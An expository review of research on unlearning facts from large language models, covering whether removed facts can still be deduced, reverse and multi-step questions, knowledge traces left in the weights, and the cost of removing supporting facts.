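In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call unlearning superficial if the removed fact can still be deduced from facts left in the model, and deep if it can't. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For example, if Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, then Wyatt is Camila's child.

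One study removed 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods. The simplest was gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the right answer less likely. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), also lowers the answer's probability but limits how far the model moves from its original state.

Removing a minimal set of facts is enough to block every deduction of a given fact. A set is minimal if keeping any one of its facts would allow the deduction again. There can be several such sets, and one can contain more than ten facts. Wu and colleagues defined recall as the share of a minimal set that the model had lost, using the set that gave the highest share. They defined accuracy as the share of all facts outside that set that the model kept.

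No method averaged at least 80% on both recall and accuracy. When recall was at least 80%, the highest accuracy came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts. Even 80% recall isn't enough to prevent deduction, because blocking every deduction requires removing a complete minimal set of facts, which would make recall 100%.

Because this test applies the rules outside the model, it shows that someone could deduce the fact from the model's other answers, but not that the model itself would.

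Real facts rarely come with such exact rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) removed 200 real facts from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After the removal, they tested each model on related facts and collected those it still marked as true. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the removed one. The effectiveness score was the fraction by which this rating fell, so 1 means complete removal and 0 means no effect.

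In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when rated with related facts taken into account than when rated on the removed fact alone. Some of these drops were small in absolute terms, because many methods had barely worked in the first place. For example, a change from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74% drop. In one of the more successful settings, NPO on Llama, the score fell only from 0.690 to 0.585, and 94% of the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

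The remaining support can also be fairly weak. One removed fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The rating model inferred it from two remaining facts, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. This is a reasonable guess but not a deduction. PhD students' ratings of 50 cases correlated strongly with the model's, so people seem to find such evidence persuasive too.

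The basic finding has held up in newer work. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods on three models and found that models could still produce removed facts through other chains of reasoning.

### Asking from the other end

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested the reverse direction separately. They trained models to forget facts from Wikidata using only direct questions, then tested them with direct questions, paraphrases, reverse questions and questions that required several facts. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. For these four kinds of question, a higher score means less overlap with the right answer and therefore more forgetting. In the last column, a higher score means the model kept more of what it should keep. NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' own method, adds training on related facts to NPO.

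| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Reverse | Several steps | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent almost eliminated correct answers to direct questions but had no such effect on reverse questions, as we would expect if the model stores the two directions separately. NPO also affected reverse questions, though less than direct ones, so unlearning can sometimes spread to the other direction. In Llama 3 8B, NPO raised the direct score from 0.074 to 0.635 and the reverse score from 0.096 to 0.209.

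The perfect scores for NEDS should be read with caution. In Llama, its direct score was also 1.000 in the main results but only 0.062 in a later robustness test. Another analysis found that the average probability of the removed answers fell only from 0.943 to 0.786. Unlearning also unexpectedly improved Mistral's score on the facts it was supposed to keep, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how the model words its answers. The difference between directions is probably more reliable than the exact numbers, since it appears with several methods in both models.

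### Traces in the weights

Questions can't show whether unused knowledge remains in the weights. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for it there directly. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ mⱼvⱼ

The weights mⱼ depend on the input, while the vectors vⱼ are parameters of the model. Passing vⱼ through the output layer shows which tokens it promotes. For one vector in Llama 2 7B, these included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand", all connected with Harry Potter.

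Hong and colleagues collected 285 such vectors from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about the vector's concept much more than answers about other concepts. They then tried to remove everything the model knew about each concept. The table gives some results for Llama. Answer similarity compares the model's answers before and after unlearning, so 1 would mean no change.

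| Method | Overlap in the vector's top tokens | Answer similarity: target concept | Answer similarity: other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the vector directly | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient ascent and NPO changed the answers greatly but barely changed the vectors. They probably reduced the weights mⱼ or changed other parts of the model, so that the stored information no longer affected the answers. They also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so general damage to the model may account for much of their apparent success.

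Damaging a single vector, out of about 350,000 in the model, had a large effect on answers about its concept. The low overlap score is expected, because it measures the same vector that the method damages. The answers didn't change completely, so other parameters probably hold some of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues also chose concepts that had a dedicated vector, which many facts may lack.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) supports the main finding using a type of network that is easier to interpret. Erasing a target without harming other knowledge left traces of the target in the weights, and further training on the target easily restored it.

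### Removing a fact where the model looks it up

If enrichment adds the identity of Ana's mother to the state at "Ana", removing the fact there should block more ways of retrieving it than changing a later step would. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In one experiment, they trained the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping their answers for other athletes unchanged.

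They compared several sets of weights to train. One set was the feed-forward layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying an athlete's sport rose quickly, which suggests that these layers look up the sport. Another set, with the same number of parameters, was the components that causal tracing identified as important to the output.

When the questions were changed to multiple choice, models whose lookup layers had been trained gave the new answer over 40% more often than models in which other components had been trained. After further training, about 20% of the old answers returned in the models with trained lookup layers, compared with as much as 63% when causal tracing was used to choose which components to train.

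Probes gave a similar result. After Guo and colleagues trained the components identified through causal tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The probe's accuracy was lowest when they trained the lookup layers instead.

The choice of components mattered much less when the target was every athlete in one sport. Editing the lookup layers also worked best on multiple-choice questions about facts from CounterFact, so the benefit isn't limited to sports. But these experiments replaced answers instead of removing them. Sports are an easy case for this approach, because a linear map can often recover an athlete's sport from the athlete's hidden state. If a model retrieves the name of a person's mother only after it has processed the question, changing the enrichment layers may not remove that fact.

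### The cost of deeper removal

The most direct way to stop a model from deducing a removed fact is to remove the facts that support it too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using 100 facts per model from the Harry Potter books. They tried to find the set of facts whose removal would do the least damage while breaking every chain of reasoning they had found.

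Suppose there are two ways to work out Ana's mother, and the numbers are the model's confidence in each fact:

Ana's brother is Leo (0.9), and Leo's mother is Eva (0.6)  
Ana's father is Karl (0.7), and Karl's wife is Eva (0.8)

Removing one fact from each line is enough. The method minimizes the total confidence of the facts it removes, so it removes the facts about Leo's mother and Ana's father, which total 1.3. All four facts total 3.0. Low confidence is only a rough sign that a fact matters little.

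The table shows results for a version of NPO that also trains on facts to keep. The first score for each model measures how much unlearning weakened the chains of reasoning, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every chain broken). The second score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
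|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and cheapest set | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

The Qwen results are the best evidence that deep unlearning can work without ruining the surrounding knowledge. In Gemma, removing all the supporting facts broke nearly every chain but changed four-fifths of the nearby answers, while the milder option left many chains usable.

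These scores don't count all the damage. The test of nearby knowledge excludes the supporting facts, so deliberately removing the fact about who Leo's mother is wouldn't count as damage, even though nobody asked to remove it. The method can also miss chains. Its search found at least one valid chain for 93% of the targets in Gemma and 96% in Qwen. Reading hidden states as well as the model's answers increased the number of valid chains in Gemma from 828 to 1,376, so the answers alone don't reveal all the relevant connections.

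Removing more facts at once was harder. Averaged over five unlearning methods in Qwen, the score for weakening chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Results were also much worse when Wang and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. With the method in the table, the score for the cheapest set in Qwen fell from 0.883 to −0.051, meaning the chains became slightly stronger.

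### Does the form of the relation matter?

Few unlearning tests compare relations by their form, and *GONE* is unusual in separating the two directions. Dahal and colleagues also found that commonsense relations, such as what an object is used for, were harder to remove than facts from Wikidata. But they left these relations out of their main reverse tests because reverse questions about them often have several right answers. This avoids unfair scoring but excludes the cases that would show whether cardinality matters.

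Wu and colleagues found that removing a family relationship did more damage to other family relationships than to biographical facts. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. This could be because family relations have similar representations, or because the family facts are closely connected to each other and to the facts being removed.

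The link between the form of a relation and unlearning is mostly inferred from how models recall facts. If the same attention heads read capitals for every country, changing those heads should be a good way to block the whole relation. Elhelo and Geva blocked it by switching off heads, but the countries' hidden states could still have contained the capitals. Removing only Poland's capital requires a change that depends on both Poland and the relation. For a symmetric relation such as marriage, the fact may have to be removed separately for each spouse.

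Cardinality could matter because softmax redistributes a removed answer's probability among the other answers. Suppose Eva has two children, Ana and Leo, and a model completes "Eva's child is" with "Ana" 50% of the time, "Leo" 40% and other names 10%. If unlearning lowers only Ana's logit, the other probabilities keep their proportions, so Leo's rises towards 80%. In a one-to-many relation like this, another correct answer can replace the removed one. "Ana's mother is" has only one correct answer, so removing it shifts probability to wrong names unless training also teaches the model to decline. In practice, changing the weights can also affect Leo's logit, so whether the model still names him would have to be tested.
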